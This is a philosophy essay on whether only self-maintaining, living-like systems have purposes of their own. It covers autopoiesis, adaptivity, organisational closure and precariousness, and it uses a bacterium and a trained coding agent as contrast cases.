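# Life-based criteria of genuine purpose and the charge of biological chauvinism

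## Two kinds of purpose and two ways of drawing the line wrongly

Under a life-based criterion of purpose, a system has purposes of its own only if it is organised like a living thing, which produces and maintains itself under threat of breakdown. The criterion does not require carbon or cells, so a machine with the right organisation could in principle qualify. Its modern version comes largely from the enactive approach, which the biologist Francisco Varela began and which grounds mind and meaning in the self-maintenance of living beings. Opponents call the view biological chauvinism, meaning that it denies purposes to machines merely because they are unlike us.

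Two cases illustrate the claim. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims in short straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar around it is rising, so over many runs it drifts towards the sugar, which it uses to keep itself alive. The other case is a trained agent, an artificial system whose goal-directed behaviour came from machine learning rather than hand-written rules. Suppose someone asks it to move a company's billing software from one programming language to another. For hours it reads files, writes code and runs tests. When a test fails, it looks for the cause and tries again, until all the tests pass.

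The agent's task is far longer and harder than the bacterium's, yet on the life-based criterion only the bacterium has a purpose of its own. The agent has only the purposes that people gave it. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) states that organisms make themselves and therefore pursue intrinsic goals, whereas an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside". *Transforming Agency* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about ChatGPT. It argues that the chatbot does not sustain itself as an individual, gets its standards of success from its training, and is fundamentally reactive. The paper grants a purposive structure to the procedures of so-called reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, but denies that this makes them genuine agents. Its point about self-sustaining individuality applies equally to an agent that works for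 hours, though the charge of reactivity may not.

### Intrinsic and derived purpose

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the boiler on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. In a legitimate sense, it has a goal. But 20 degrees is the goal because a householder turned the dial, and the dial has that effect because a manufacturer built the device that way. If an electrician wires it backwards, so that it heats a hot room, only the householder is worse off.

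A purpose of this sort is derived, meaning that the system has it only because a designer, user or owner supplied it. A system has an intrinsic purpose because of what the system itself is or does. The philosopher Fermín Fulda makes the same distinction in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, where he classes the goals of thermostats and guided missiles as derivative and reserves the word "agent" for natural systems that determine their own goals.

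Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the distinction between the two kinds of purpose to Aristotle and Kant. A knife is for cutting because its maker or user has that use for it, while an organism appears to direct its own activity towards growth, survival and reproduction. Kant explained this by arguing that the parts of an organism are both means and ends for one another. The heart and lungs keep each other alive, for example, but no two parts of a knife do this. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, combined this idea with Hans Jonas's philosophy and the theory of autopoiesis, the organisation of a system whose processes continuously produce the components that make up those same processes. They believed that this combination allowed a firmer account of natural purpose than Kant's.

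Nahas also argues that derived purpose depends on something else that already has purposes, so not all purpose can be derived. This seems right, but it shows only that something has intrinsic purposes, and leaves open whether that thing must be alive.

Having a maker cannot be the whole difference either. If chemists assembled a working bacterium from bottled ingredients, it would have the same organisation as a wild one and swim towards sugar in the same way. A defender of the life-based criterion should therefore grant it the same purpose, even if the chemists built it to order. So the fact that people trained the agent is not by itself a reason to call its purposes derived; the reason has to come from what the agent is like now.

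### The cybernetic account

The best-known account of purpose that ignores life altogether is Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They proposed to look only at an object's inputs and outputs and to set aside its material and internal structure. They defined behaviour as purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.

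Rosenblueth and colleagues were interested in negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal alters behaviour so as to close the gap. A machine that chases a moving light steers by the light's direction, and when it swings too far to one side the signal turns it back. If the damping is poor, each correction overshoots by more than the last until the machine misses the light. They saw the same failure in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand oscillates more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. This likeness led them to suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback. They used one description for the amoeba, the patient and the machine, and reported that no qualitative difference between organisms and machines had yet been found that would require separate descriptions.

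They also called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that the torpedo seeks a goal as part of its own performance, which a clock or a gun does not. This use of "intrinsic" is easily confused with the one defined above, under which the torpedo's purpose is derived because the navy chose the target.

Nahas argues that the cyberneticians could not make sense of the older distinction, and recalls the philosopher Richard Taylor's 1950 reply to them. By the 1943 definition, a weighted roulette wheel is purposeful, and so is a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, because each arrives at a definite final condition. This reply works against the broad definition but does little against the narrower one, which requires the error itself to steer the behaviour, because no error signal stopped the clock. The narrower definition still cannot distinguish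 the torpedo from the bacterium.

Later writers replaced the single mechanism with two marks that an observer can check, persistence and plasticity. Fulda defines persistence as the ability to hold a course to the goal despite disturbances, and plasticity as the ability to reach the goal by changing course. In his example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left. How the cheetah would have responded to different moves reveals its goal more than the path it actually ran does.

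Both running cases have these marks. The bacterium keeps drifting towards the sugar when a current knocks it about, and it changes direction if an experimenter moves the sugar. The agent writes a substitute if a program library it needs does not exist in the new language. The thermostat also has these marks, to a small degree. So anyone defending the asymmetry has to look beyond behaviour, as Fulda does when he adds that an agent's goals must come from the system itself.

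### Functionalism, chauvinism and liberalism

Functionalism is one way to look past behaviour without mentioning life. It holds that a state is mental or purposive because of the causal role it plays, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with pain. Suppose pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause distress, a desire to be rid of it, and wincing. In humans, some type of nerve activity may play that role. If a silicon state plays it in a Martian, the Martian is in pain too. Different physical states can therefore play the same role in different creatures, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

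*Troubles with Functionalism* (Block 1978) describes a drinks machine that sells a Coke for ten cents and has two internal states. In the first state, a dime yields a Coke, while a nickel yields nothing and moves the machine to the second state. In the second state, a nickel yields a Coke, a dime yields a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. The states can be made of levers, relays or anything else, as long as these relations hold. Nobody thinks this machine has desires, but a functionalist about purpose will describe a far richer system in a similar way. On this view, a state is a goal if it determines what counts as error, activates means of reaching the goal, and stops doing so once the system has reached it. This definition does not rule out a trained agent in advance.

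The terms for both errors come from Block's paper, which calls a theory chauvinist if it denies mental properties to systems that have them, and liberal if it attributes them to systems that lack them. To illustrate chauvinism, Block imagines that we trade and do science with Martians and enjoy their films and novels, then discover that their inner psychology works quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude human chauvinism to conclude that they therefore have no thoughts or desires. His example of liberalism is a wealthy sheikh who gains control of Bolivia's economy and manipulates it until its credits, debits and growth rates stand in the same abstract relations as the sheikh's own mental states. A theory based only on abstract relations would imply that the economy has a mind, and Block treats it as settled that it doesn't.

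Block doubted that any description of inputs and outputs avoids both errors. A description in terms of arms, legs and neurons excludes strange creatures, but one abstract enough to include them also includes Bolivia's economy.

He was writing about minds, but the same two risks apply to purpose. A criterion based only on error correction counts a thermostat as having purpose. *From Text to Life* (2024) mentions a permissive sense of autonomy that covers most artificial agents once they have some control over how to act. The life-based criterion risks wrongly excluding trained agents, though it is hardly chauvinist in the narrow sense of favouring humans, since it admits bacteria. It may also be too liberal if storms turn out to maintain themselves in the relevant way.

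"Chauvinism" and "liberalism" both name mistakes, so neither charge works as an argument until someone has shown whether the system in question has the property. Block could rely on cases that he expected his readers to judge as he did, but there are fewer such cases for purpose. The thermostat seems safe to exclude, but three serious scientists called a torpedo intrinsically purposeful.

### Consciousness, intelligence and moral status

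Arguments about purpose easily turn into arguments about other things, most often consciousness. Fulda assumes from the start that biological agency requires no consciousness, rationality or mental representation of goals, and many biologists who speak of agency agree. Others object to the word "agency" because of its association with consciousness. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the biologist Sonia Sultan defends an agency of organisms that expresses "neither conscious desire nor intentionality". The philosopher James DiFrisco replies that agency is a psychological notion drawn from talk about people, and that applying it to all life implies a hidden self-awareness.

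Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, distinguish a thinner and a thicker claim in the life-based literature. The thinner claim is that an organism is the purpose of its own self-production, because its parts and the whole generate one another. The thicker claim is that this purposiveness is in some sense manifest to the organism, which thereby has a concerned point of view. Enactive writers usually connect the two through adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is drifting towards breakdown and to turn back. Whether such a point of view involves experience is a separate question, and authors are not always careful about it. *Transforming Agency*, for example, faults ChatGPT for lacking "concern or awareness" for whether it achieves a goal, but concern and awareness require different evidence, and a bacterium may well fail a test of awareness too.

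In his most famous example, Block imagines the people of China, linked by radio, running an artificial body for an hour by following the rules that describe one person's mind. He mainly doubts whether the whole system feels anything. He grants that a system sharing our actual psychology would share whatever states psychology explains, and he thinks it is at least conceivable that psychology explains belief and desire. Being sure that the system has no feelings is therefore not yet a reason to deny that it has goals.

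Intelligence is easier to separate from purpose. Defenders of the life-based criterion can accept that the bacterium has almost no intelligence and that the agent, by most working definitions, has a good deal, so listing more of the agent's achievements is no objection to their view. Moral status, the question of whether a being's interests count for their own sake, is also distinct from purpose. On the life-based view, boiling drinking water thwarts millions of genuine purposes, yet few people think it wrong. Granting that the agent has purposes of its own would therefore not settle what anyone owes it. An agent without them could still do harm, just as a torpedo can sink ships even though its purpose is wholly derived.

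### Three open questions

The strength of the life-based criterion depends first on whether precariousness explains anything. A bacterium that stopped feeding would fall apart, but it is not obvious why that danger should make its behaviour purposeful when the same behaviour in a system under no threat would not count as purposeful.

The criterion could be either a definition or a finding. If "a purpose of its own" means the purpose of a self-maintaining system, the definition alone excludes the agent, and no discovery about agents could change that. If the criterion is a finding, its defenders should be able to describe a case that would count against it.

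Excluding trained agents is principled if it rests on a difference that is relevant to having purposes, and if defenders apply the same test to organisms and storms as to machines.

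## How a self-producing system is said to acquire norms of its own

To show that a bacterium has a purpose of its own, a defender of the life-based criterion has to find a norm that applies to the bacterium although nobody set it. A norm is a standard by which a state or action counts as better or worse. Defenders usually argue for such norms by starting from Kant's account of organisms, adding Jonas's reflections on metabolism, and then trying to give both a biological basis.

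### Kant's natural purpose

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant called an organism a natural purpose, meaning a thing that is "both cause and effect of itself". His example was a tree, which produces other trees of its kind and also produces itself by turning water and nutrients into wood and leaves. Its parts also preserve one another, since the tree grows the leaves but dies if it keeps losing them.

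*With Kant, Beyond Kant* separates two requirements in this idea. First, the parts must owe their existence and form to their relation to the whole, as they do in a watch, where each wheel has its shape because of the watchmaker's plan. Second, the parts must produce one another, and so combine into a whole without a plan in anyone's mind. A watch does not meet this second requirement, because its wheels do not produce one another.

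Kant found the two requirements hard to reconcile. He thought natural science explains a whole by its parts and never the reverse. The only case he understood in which a whole determines its parts was the artefact, where the idea of the finished thing guides the maker, and an organism has no maker that science could appeal to. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, describe the result as a conflict between two rules of inquiry, one to judge all material things as possible by mechanical laws alone and the other to accept that some things cannot be judged that way. Kant responded by treating purpose as a guide to judgement. Biologists have to study an organism as if an idea of the whole governed its parts, but they may not conclude that any such cause exists. Weber and Varela stress that Kant left open whether organisms are ultimately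 mere mechanisms, because he thought the human mind could not settle the matter.

In this account, norms come with the idea of the whole. Suppose one egg produces a normal chick and another a malformed chick that cannot survive. The laws of physics explain both equally well and give no reason to call either a failure. An embryologist who calls the second chick a failure is comparing it with a whole it was supposed to become. In Kant's view, biology cannot do without this comparison, but it is the embryologist who makes it. The life-based criterion needs a standard that holds for the chick whether or not anyone is studying it.

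### Jonas on metabolism

The philosopher Hans Jonas looked for that standard in metabolism. Unlike a stone, which persists by keeping the same matter, a living cell persists only by exchanging its matter, and it dies if the exchange stops for good. The cell is therefore free of any particular molecules but always needs new ones, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom".

*Life, sense-making, and subjectivity* (Bogotá, 2024) explains how Jonas derived purpose from metabolism. On his account, metabolism gives the organism an identity that does not depend on an observer defining its boundaries. Because the organism must keep renewing this identity with material from outside, it has needs, which direct it outwards to whatever could satisfy them. Jonas described this directedness as concern, and he thought that concern must have an inner side, a self to which the outcome matters.

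Jonas recognized that we cannot conclude from chemistry alone that an organism with needs also has concerns. He imagined a god who is a perfect mathematician but has no body. This god could follow every reaction in a cell but would see only molecules entering, changing and leaving. According to Jonas, the god would miss that the cell has something at stake, which we can recognize because we are alive ourselves and "happen to have inside knowledge". Weber and Varela take this as a reversal of Kant. For most of his career, Kant treated purpose as a form that our thinking imposes on organisms. Jonas replied that we first meet purpose in our own wish to go on living, and that this wish is itself a fact about an organism.

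The reply works well for human beings, because anyone who sets out to show that there are no purposes in nature has a purpose in doing so. It is much weaker for bacteria. Humans have both a metabolism and a nervous system, and introspection does not reveal which of them the wish to go on living depends on. Someone who thought that purposes require a brain could accept everything Jonas says about humans and still deny that *E. coli* has purposes. So the argument needs a theory of which feature of organisms gives rise to purpose.

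### Autopoiesis and the argument of *Life after Kant*

Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana had developed a candidate in Santiago in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components meeting two conditions. The components continuously regenerate the network, and they make the system a distinguishable unit in its surroundings. In a cell, enzymes drive the reactions that build more enzymes and the fatty molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory fails the first condition because it produces cars, not the machinery that makes them.

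Maturana and Varela originally thought that this theory removed purpose from biology. As García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, recounts, they called living systems "purposeless" machines and held that talk of aims belongs to an observer's description. Varela was slow to change his mind. Bogotá cites an email exchange of 1999 in which he told the philosopher Evan Thompson that he preferred to avoid the "elusive principle of purpose". *Life after Kant*, which appeared after his death, embraces that principle. Its central argument comes down to three claims:

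1. A self-producing system makes itself into a distinct unit, and the continuation of that unit is a norm for what the system does.
2. The system evaluates what it encounters by this norm, as something to approach or to avoid.
3. The system therefore has a perspective from which its surroundings have value.

Weber and Varela illustrate the second claim with a bacterium in a sugar solution. A sucrose molecule is food only in relation to a cell whose metabolism can use it to keep going. They therefore distinguish an organism's environment, the physical impacts it receives, from its world, the environment as the organism evaluates it. In their view, every contact an organism has with its world carries some kind of value.

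The sugar example shows that being food is a relation, but many relations involve no evaluation. Water dissolves salt but not oil, and nobody infers from this that salt has a perspective on water. The argument depends on whether the bacterium evaluates the sugar or merely reacts with it, and the definition of autopoiesis does not mention evaluation.

### Adaptivity

In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo, a leading enactive theorist, accepted that self-production defines a norm but objected that a system which merely produces itself cannot evaluate anything by that norm. Self-production, or autopoiesis, is all or nothing, since a system either is producing itself or has stopped. Someone who has just fallen off a cliff is as alive as someone standing at the top, and the fall doesn't violate the norm of self-production until impact. A system governed only by this norm may be robust enough to survive some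 disturbances, but it cannot treat a worsening situation differently from an improving one.

Thompson's *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011) describes vesicles, tiny closed sacs made in the laboratory, that catalyse the production of their own membranes and can even repair ruptures. They meet a minimal version of the definition of autopoiesis, but they have no internal metabolism and do not adjust how they interact with their surroundings, as even the simplest bacterium does. Thompson, a longtime collaborator of Varela, concludes that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient. If Weber and Varela's second claim followed from their first, these vesicles would already be evaluating the liquid around them.

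Di Paolo proposed adding adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings. A system's viability limits are the boundary of the states in which it can continue to exist. When an adaptive system comes close enough to this boundary, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards it from those that lead away, and acts to weaken or reverse the dangerous ones.

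A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose that a single number x, the amount of energy a cell has in store, describes the cell's state, and that the cell can go on rebuilding itself only while x is above 2. The viability set is then every value of x above 2, and its boundary is at x = 2. The norm that comes with bare autopoiesis is a function with only two values:

N(x) = 1 if x > 2, and N(x) = 0 otherwise.

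Two cells can both have x = 5 while one gains a unit of energy every minute and the other loses one. N is 1 for both, and it stays at 1 for the second cell until that cell dies three minutes later. Until then, they differ in their drift dx/dt, the rate at which x changes, which is +1 in the first cell and −1 in the second. An adaptive cell has a mechanism that responds to the sign of the drift. When the drift is negative and x is getting low, the mechanism changes what the cell does, perhaps making it break down a reserve or move in a new direction, until the drift turns positive.

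A real cell has many variables, so its viability set is a region in a many-dimensional space, and its drift is an arrow showing where its state is heading. When the arrow points toward the edge of the region, an adaptive system turns it back before the state gets there. The system does not have to measure its distance from the edge directly. For a swimming bacterium, a recent rise or fall in nutrient concentration is usually a good enough sign of how it is doing.

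Adding adaptivity gives the second claim a basis. The system now responds differently to states that lead towards its own breakdown and states that lead away from it, so its states can be better or worse short of death. It can also make mistakes, for example by swimming towards a poison that it takes up as if it were sugar. Enactive writers call the resulting conduct sense-making, and in Bogotá's account it is the most basic form of cognition.

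Adaptivity alone would not be enough either, because even a thermostat corrects errors. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) object that the cybernetic definition of a goal applies whether or not a designer chose the goal. A householder can move the thermostat from 20 degrees to 18 and still have a thermostat. Nobody can choose a different limit for the cell, because its limit is the level below which the cell no longer exists. The trained agent that translates billing software has no such limit in its task, since it does not stop existing when a test fails. Di Paolo's repair therefore needs both self-production, which fixes a limit that nobody assigned, and adaptivity, which adjusts the system's behaviour to stay within that limit.

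### The organisational account

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), Mossio, Saborido and Moreno reach a similar conclusion without relying on Jonas's notion of concern. They define the functions of an organism's parts by what those parts contribute to the organism's self-maintenance. On their view, both purposes and norms depend on how the organism is organised now.

This account relies on the notion of a constraint, a structure that channels a process without being altered by it while the process runs. An enzyme, for example, speeds up the conversion of one substance into another and comes out of the reaction unchanged. Over hours or days, however, the enzyme degrades, and the cell has to replace it. Montévil and Mossio (2015) describe a network as closed when its constraints depend on and maintain one another. Matter and energy still flow through the system, so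 "closed" refers only to the pattern of dependence among the constraints. The organisation as a whole then helps to bring about the conditions for its own existence, which Montévil and Mossio call self-determination.

In the heart, for example, the chambers and valves are constraints on the blood because they turn the squeezing of muscle into one-way flow. A single beat leaves the valves and muscle practically unchanged. Over weeks, though, the proteins in the heart muscle break down, and its cells rebuild them from amino acids, using energy that they release with the help of oxygen. The amino acids come from the gut and the oxygen from the lungs, and both reach the heart in blood that the heart itself has pumped. The gut and lungs are also constraints, on digestion and gas exchange, and they depend on the same circulation, so the heart and these organs help to maintain each other.

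Mossio and Bich argue that the goal of a self-producing system is its own conditions of existence. An animal still has a beating heart partly because the beating has kept the animal alive. This does not require a cause to work backwards in time, since Monday's heartbeats help to maintain the heart that beats on Tuesday. Gambarotto and Mossio discuss backward causation as a traditional objection to purposes in nature.

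The account also gives a norm for the system's parts. A heart that quivers without moving blood fails at something its own continued existence depends on. A heart also makes a thumping noise, but the noise maintains nothing, so a silent heart would not be defective for lacking it.

Not every loop qualifies. Rain feeds rivers and lakes, and water evaporating from the lakes forms clouds that bring more rain. Some philosophers are willing to call this cycle purposive, but Mossio and Bich are not, because they see it as only a chain of transformations that outside conditions are enough to determine. The water does not build and maintain the structures that direct its flow the way an animal builds and maintains its heart.

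The organisational account mainly explains how the arrangement of parts gives rise to purpose, and its clearest results concern the functions of parts. Enactive writers are more interested in the behaviour of the whole organism, and they use its purposiveness to explain cognition. Gambarotto and Mossio narrow this difference by saying that closure is not sufficient for autonomy and that autonomous systems must also regulate their behaviour in response to disturbances, a requirement close to Di Paolo's adaptivity.

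### From "fatal" to "bad"

Both accounts move from the claim that some state would end the system to the claim that this state is bad for it. The first claim is about causes and effects, and the second does not obviously follow from it.

A statement of what a thing needs in order to last becomes a norm only if something makes lasting the goal. The cell's energy must stay above 2 for the cell to continue. In the same way, the tide must stay out for a sandcastle to continue, but high tide does not frustrate any purpose of the sandcastle.

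Defenders of the life-based criterion can answer that the sandcastle does nothing to keep itself in existence, whereas the cell exists only because of what it does. They can also explain why survival is the cell's goal and its other regular effects are not. A cell gives off heat and uses up the sugar around it as reliably as it maintains itself, but only the maintenance explains why the cell is still there. This reason for singling out one effect as the goal comes from the cell's causal structure rather than from anybody's interests. It seems to be enough for a norm in the thin sense of a standard of success and failure.

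García-Valdecasas argues that closure and self-determination are not enough for norms of the relevant kind, because they do not identify a beneficiary, someone or something for whose good the work takes place. He also points out that a self-organising process tends to speed up the flow of energy or material through it, and so to use up the conditions that sustain it. His preferred theory, teleodynamics, requires several such processes linked so that each restrains the others' tendency to undermine themselves. This may well be a better account of how life resists decay. It is less clear that it identifies a beneficiary, because this mutual restraint is again a fact about which processes sustain which. If that fact is enough to introduce a good, it is hard to see why closure would not be enough too.

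Adaptivity narrows the gap somewhat. Unlike the sandcastle, an adaptive cell behaves differently depending on whether its condition is improving or worsening. An observer who calls one direction better is therefore using a distinction that already guides the cell's behaviour. But the cell is still responding to a sign through a mechanism, which a chemist could describe completely without the word "better". So adaptivity supports the thinner of the two claims that Hverven and Netland distinguish, that an organism is the purpose of its own self-production. The thicker claim, that the organism has a concerned point of view, needs a further premise.

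### Maturana's objection

Maturana continued to reject purposes in nature after Varela had accepted them. In his view, every physical system, living or not, changes only in ways that its own structure determines, and outside events merely trigger those changes. Pressing play on a tape recorder starts the machine, but its structure determines that music comes out. If self-determination means only this, tape recorders have it as well as bacteria.

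Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, use Maturana's ideas against the enactive argument. They contrast an arrow, which has a beginning, an end and a direction, with a circle, which has none of these. The activity of a swimming bacterium is circular, since its movements change what it senses and what it senses changes its movements. This circuit runs through both the cell and the surrounding liquid, and nothing in it marks one part as the organism and another as the organism's target. They suggest that we see the bacterium's behaviour as aimed at its environment partly because we watch it from the environment.

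Enactive writers might respond that the bacterium is selective, since it interacts with sugar and not with everything else in the water. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame is selective too. It needs oxygen to burn and doesn't need argon, but nobody thinks that the flame seeks oxygen or finds it valuable. They allow that circular organisation and selectivity might together be sufficient for purpose. But since neither is sufficient alone, they think enactivists need to explain why the combination would be.

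This is a good objection to Weber and Varela's original argument, which relied on little besides self-production and the fact that sugar matters to the cell's survival. It does less damage to Di Paolo's version, which Villalobos and Ward mention but decide not to discuss. A viability boundary gives the system's states a direction that a circle lacks, towards breakdown or away from it. A flame that is running out of oxygen shrinks, but it has no mechanism that registers the shrinking and responds to it. Bogotá adds that the relation between organism and environment is lopsided, because only the bacterium can regulate the exchanges between itself and the sugar gradient.

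The enactivist can also give the explanation that Villalobos and Ward ask for, if adaptivity replaces mere selectivity. Adaptivity adds steering to the limit that self-production sets, whereas a thermostat steers without having a limit of its own. Maturana could still say that "steering" and "error" are an observer's words. But the two sides would then agree about every mechanism in the cell and disagree only about whether such a mechanism amounts to a purpose.

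### Anthropomorphism and the appeal to experience

Villalobos and Ward's *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016) criticizes Jonas more directly. Jonas credited every organism with at least a rudimentary concern for its own preservation and a desire for things that promote it. Villalobos and Ward consider this anthropomorphism and think it puts enactivism at odds with the cognitive science it hopes to reform. On the usual reading of the charge, Jonas reasons by analogy: I know my own striving from the inside, and the bacterium behaves rather as I do when I strive, so there must be something similar inside the bacterium. This inference is weak because it generalizes from one kind of case to creatures that differ from us in almost every other respect.

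Bogotá, who is on the enactive side, identifies a further gap. Enactive writers tend to argue that because organisms are adaptive and self-producing, they have a concerned existence, and therefore a perspective. But only something with a perspective can be concerned, so concern cannot establish that organisms have a perspective. Weber and Varela avoided this difficulty by attributing subjectivity to all living things from the start. Many later writers still described organisms as concerned but no longer attributed subjectivity to them. Thompson argued in 2007 that sense-making does not require sentience. He has since said that his arguments no longer convince him, although he sees no conclusive reason to believe the opposite.

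Villalobos and Ward's paper drew several published replies:

- *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* argues that enactivism does try to justify its claims about purpose scientifically, and that if anything it pays too little attention to human experience.
- *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* accepts the label and defends a "modern anthropomorphism" that it considers compatible with today's varied life sciences.
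- *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* contends that the word "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous, and that in one of its senses the critics are open to the same accusation.

Of the three, the appeal to a scientific justification seems the most promising. But if adaptivity and self-production are enough to justify talk of purposes, then the critics were right that enactivists don't need the appeal to inner experience. Showing that the critics are also anthropomorphic would not make it more likely that bacteria are concerned about anything.

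A different defence treats our own experience as a condition of recognising organisms. Thompson says that living is "sense-making in precarious conditions", where precarious means roughly that the organism has to keep working or it will fall apart. He presents this as a description of how living things appear to us, not as a definition with necessary and sufficient conditions. In his view, we can see a bacterium as a single being with a world, and not just as a collection of reactions, only because we experience ourselves as beings of that kind.

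Bogotá wants enactivists to rely more heavily on experience. Without it, he argues, sense-making is only a selective response to the environment, which natural selection can explain without supposing that the organism makes sense of anything. He draws on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the philosophical study of the structures of experience), for the idea that phenomenology can explain things as well as describe them. On an evening walk, Husserl sees lights flash up in the Rhine valley and immediately sees them as one string. He explains this by regularities in how things stand out together in experience, not by the physical causes of the light. Bogotá thinks that we encounter organisms as subjects in a comparable way, through empathy, and that biology depends on this encounter. He concludes that organisms are subjects "in the broadest of senses".

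Biologists may well come to pick out organisms as a topic through empathy. But people also feel empathy for stuffed toys and cartoon shapes, so the defence needs a way to tell when the thing they empathise with is really a subject. The obvious test is to look at how the thing works, which means returning to adaptivity and self-production. Bogotá might reject the demand for a test, since he calls for a biology that does not treat organisms purely as objects. In that case, the argument will persuade only people who have already given up the ordinary view of what biology does.

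### From a heuristic to a fact

A Kantian could accept everything in the previous defence. Kant himself held that living beings like us cannot help seeing organisms as purposive, but he denied that this tells us what organisms are like in themselves. Weber and Varela believe they are entitled to go further because research on self-organisation has since shown how a whole can arise from its parts without a planner, and Jonas has explained how we can know purpose from the inside. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* notes that a number of philosophers still treat purpose as a heuristic. For them, a detailed account of how a cell makes itself is one more success for mechanical explanation. It may explain why we are so inclined to think of the cell in terms of purposes, but it does not show that the cell has any.

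The organisational account deals with this by changing the concept. Kant thought that parts could produce one another in the right way only if an idea of the whole guided them. Mossio and his colleagues keep the mutual production but drop the guiding idea. They also allow two kinds of cause, where Kant's view of science allowed one, so a constraint such as an enzyme counts as a cause alongside the material it acts on. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* judges that this succeeds in making purpose part of nature, but that the account has yet to explain the organism's overall design.

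The organisational account therefore establishes something slightly different from what Kant denied, and its norms are more limited. Some butterflies, for example, are male on one side and female on the other. A biologist with an idea of the species' proper form can call such a butterfly malformed. But if self-maintenance is the only standard, nothing has gone wrong with the butterfly as long as it feeds, flies and keeps itself alive.

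## What precariousness means

The norms described so far all rest on the precariousness of organisms, which fall apart unless they keep working. *Extended Life* (Di Paolo, 2008) gives the word a narrower meaning than ordinary fragility, based on the idea of operational closure.

### Operational closure

Maturana and Varela introduced operational closure to describe autopoietic systems, and *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) calls it a foundation of the enactive approach. Di Paolo defines a network of processes as operationally closed if every process in it depends on some other process in the network and some other process in the network depends on it. In symbols, let p → q mean that q depends on p. A set S of processes is closed if every p in S has at least one q in S with q → p and at least one r in S with p → r.

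A much simplified bacterium might have three processes: releasing energy from sugar, making enzymes and building membrane. Making enzymes and building membrane both use the energy, and releasing it requires enzymes and a membrane to keep them together. Each process therefore depends on another in the set and supports another, so the set is closed. It is still open to its surroundings, because the bacterium needs sugar to drift in through the water. But the drifting does not depend on anything the bacterium does, so it lies outside the set. The bacterium's processes also warm the water slightly, but none of them depends on the warming, so that lies outside too.

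The definition is a little too weak. Any two closed sets together form a larger closed set, so two bacteria in different ponds would count as one closed network. Di Paolo clearly means to pick out single individuals, because he describes the network as closing on itself through mutual dependence. Requiring every process in the set to depend on every other, directly or indirectly, would fix this.

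### Why closure is too cheap

Loops of influence are common. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) gives the example of a thermostat and the house it heats. The house's temperature changes the thermostat's state, and the thermostat changes the house's temperature. This feedback loop is closed, but according to the paper it lacks the kind of closure that autonomy requires.

Di Paolo's own examples are patterns in computer models. In an artificial neural network, some units can keep exciting one another, so a pattern of activity outlasts the input that started it. Bittorio, which Varela and two co-authors described in a 1991 book, is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that all change state together by a fixed rule. Its cells form a ring, and each is either on or off. A pattern on the ring can sustain itself in the sense that each state leads to the next and eventually back to an earlier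 one.

Di Paolo grants that such patterns might qualify as operationally closed. But if the relevant processes are the rules that update the cells, they change the pattern without depending on it. If someone wipes out the pattern, the rules go on updating a blank ring exactly as before.

He therefore added a second requirement, that the closed network be precarious, meaning that its component processes would run down without the network in otherwise identical physical conditions. Suppose a biochemist reproduces one of a bacterium's reactions in a test tube, with the same enzyme, temperature, and supply of raw material. The reaction continues for a while, but the enzyme molecules gradually unfold or break. Nothing in the tube replaces them, so the reaction stops. In the bacterium, other reactions would have made new enzyme.

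The thermostat fails this test. It adjusts the temperature of the house, but neither would decay without the other. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, similarly argues that the original definition of autopoiesis admits trivial networks in which no process needs another to continue. *Extended Life* describes a precarious system as one that "produces its own preconditions", which is a stronger condition than circular influence.

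### Rocks, computers, flames and cells

Precariousness is easy to confuse with four other properties: being breakable, needing energy, being far from equilibrium and being mortal.

A hammer can break a rock, but nothing has to happen inside the rock for it to remain a rock. Its crystals do not sustain one another, and if it splits, each half stays much as it was.

According to *Every body's gotta eat*, organisms differ from machines because they have to seek energy to rebuild structures that would otherwise disintegrate irretrievably. A starved cell eventually loses the parts it would need to use any food that arrived. A computer also needs energy, and while it runs it is also far from equilibrium, the state in which nothing flows and everything is at the same temperature. Current passes through it, and its processor is hotter than the room. It stops when the power is cut, but its chips and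 wires remain intact, and it will start again when the power returns.

Di Paolo accepts that every system far from equilibrium needs resources, but he considers a precarious system special because the form of its activity depends on how its own materials tend to decay. For example, a cell needs pumps to move back the salts that leak through its membrane, and machinery to replace the enzymes that unfold.

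Precariousness is also different from mortality. A system is precarious if it would fall apart if its activity stopped, even if it isn't bound to die. *Hydra*, a small freshwater polyp, shows hardly any ageing in the laboratory, but it is precarious because it would soon die if its cells stopped renewing its tissues. The filament of an incandescent light bulb evaporates a little whenever the bulb is on, so the bulb is certain to fail. No part of the bulb renews any other part, though, so it isn't precarious.

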